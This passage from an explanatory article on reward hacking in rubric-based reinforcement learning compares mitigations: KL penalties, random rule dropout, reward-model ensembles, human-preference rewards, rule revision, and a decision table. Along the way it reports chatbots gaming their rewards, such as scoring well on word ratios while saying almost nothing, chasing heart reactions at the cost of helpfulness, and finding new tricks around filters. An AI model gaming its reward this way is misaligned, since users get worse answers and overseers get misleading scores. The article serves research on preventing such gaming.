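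A KL budget limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, rather than how long it trains. The program increases the KL penalty whenever the policy exceeds the limit set by the developers. This is easy to add, but it restricts good and bad changes alike. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only once the model had stopped learning.

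Yang and colleagues' remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the rules at each training step, so that a shortcut for one rule isn't always rewarded. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same rules, which keeps the comparison between them fair. For a model with 8 billion parameters, leaving out half the rules raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 on science questions. Leaving out 60% gave a slightly lower medical score than using all the rules.

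The method requires no extra grading, but most of its benefit comes after the medical score peaks. The best score during training was 31.5% with the method and 31.2% without it, so a team that stops training at the right time gains little. Leaving out safety rules at random would also be unwise, because TherapyGym's chatbot handled crises badly when trained without its safety penalty.

### Several reward models, and one from people

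Learned reward models make different mistakes, so developers can train several and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this idea using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Suppose three reward models give an odd reply 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and all give an ordinary reply 0.6. The first model alone would rank the odd reply higher. Averaging the scores gives a tie, while taking the lowest score favours the ordinary reply. Developers must train and run the extra models, and some good but unusual replies will also score low.

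Ensembles help only where the models disagree. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. If all the models learned from word ratios, they will all give high scores to a chatbot that says almost nothing. Three different graders could be useful for judging recall, though they may miss the same errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that a weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as a strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both.

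A reward model trained on human preferences can cover some of what the rules leave out. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, adds the reward model's score only when a response follows at least one checkable instruction, so a well-written answer that ignores them all earns nothing. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) argues that combining the two rewards forces a trade-off between compliance and general quality. It instead checks whether the answer serves the user's intent and adds trip wires to detect gaming.

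A human-preference reward offers little protection if it is simply added to other rewards. Meta's assistant became less helpful when trained to earn heart reactions, even though the helpfulness reward kept its full weight. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the response also scores high on helpfulness. "Bye" would then earn a reward when the user is leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

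### Revising the rules

Developers can also repair the rules when a check exposes a problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to do this before training starts, while CARE adds rules against gaming during training. Of these safeguards, only revision can add something the protocol's authors forgot. However, each repair closes only a known loophole, and in dialogue experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, filters sometimes led to new tricks.

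Each revision also changes what the reward means, so a score of 0.6 in one round isn't comparable with 0.6 in the next. Teams need a fixed set of test sessions and expert ratings that they never use to write rules. Someone who knows the protocol should approve the new rules, because a language model that writes them may miss the same problems as the grader.

### Deciding how to use the ratings

The choice should depend first on how much of the intended behaviour the rules capture, and then on how reliably they can be checked. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check exact requirements such as length, and a reasoning model for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses exact checks where possible, gives the grader only the information needed for each criterion, and handles critical violations separately.

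Developers should test compliance with emergency rules separately, whatever else they decide. A chatbot for patients should have its own crisis tests, and a good average on other tests shouldn't make up for failing them.

| Use of the ratings | When this makes sense | Examples | Reasons to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the ratings alone | The rules cover nearly everything that matters, the checks are reliable, and mistakes are cheap and easy to spot | Mathematics with known answers, standard forms | Outside judges who don't see the rules prefer the untrained model |
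| Train on them together with human preferences, and have experts approve each version | The rules cover part of the goal, and experts can agree on the rest | Talk share within a band, reading level with a check on meaning, therapy skills that experts rate consistently | Expert ratings stall or fall while the reward rises |
| Monitor them, but don't train on them | Experts disagree, the grader is unreliable, or the score can rise in ways that harm the user | Guided discovery, the recall ratio with its present grader, session length, hearts | A better rule or grader passes the checks, including cheap edits and blinded ratings |
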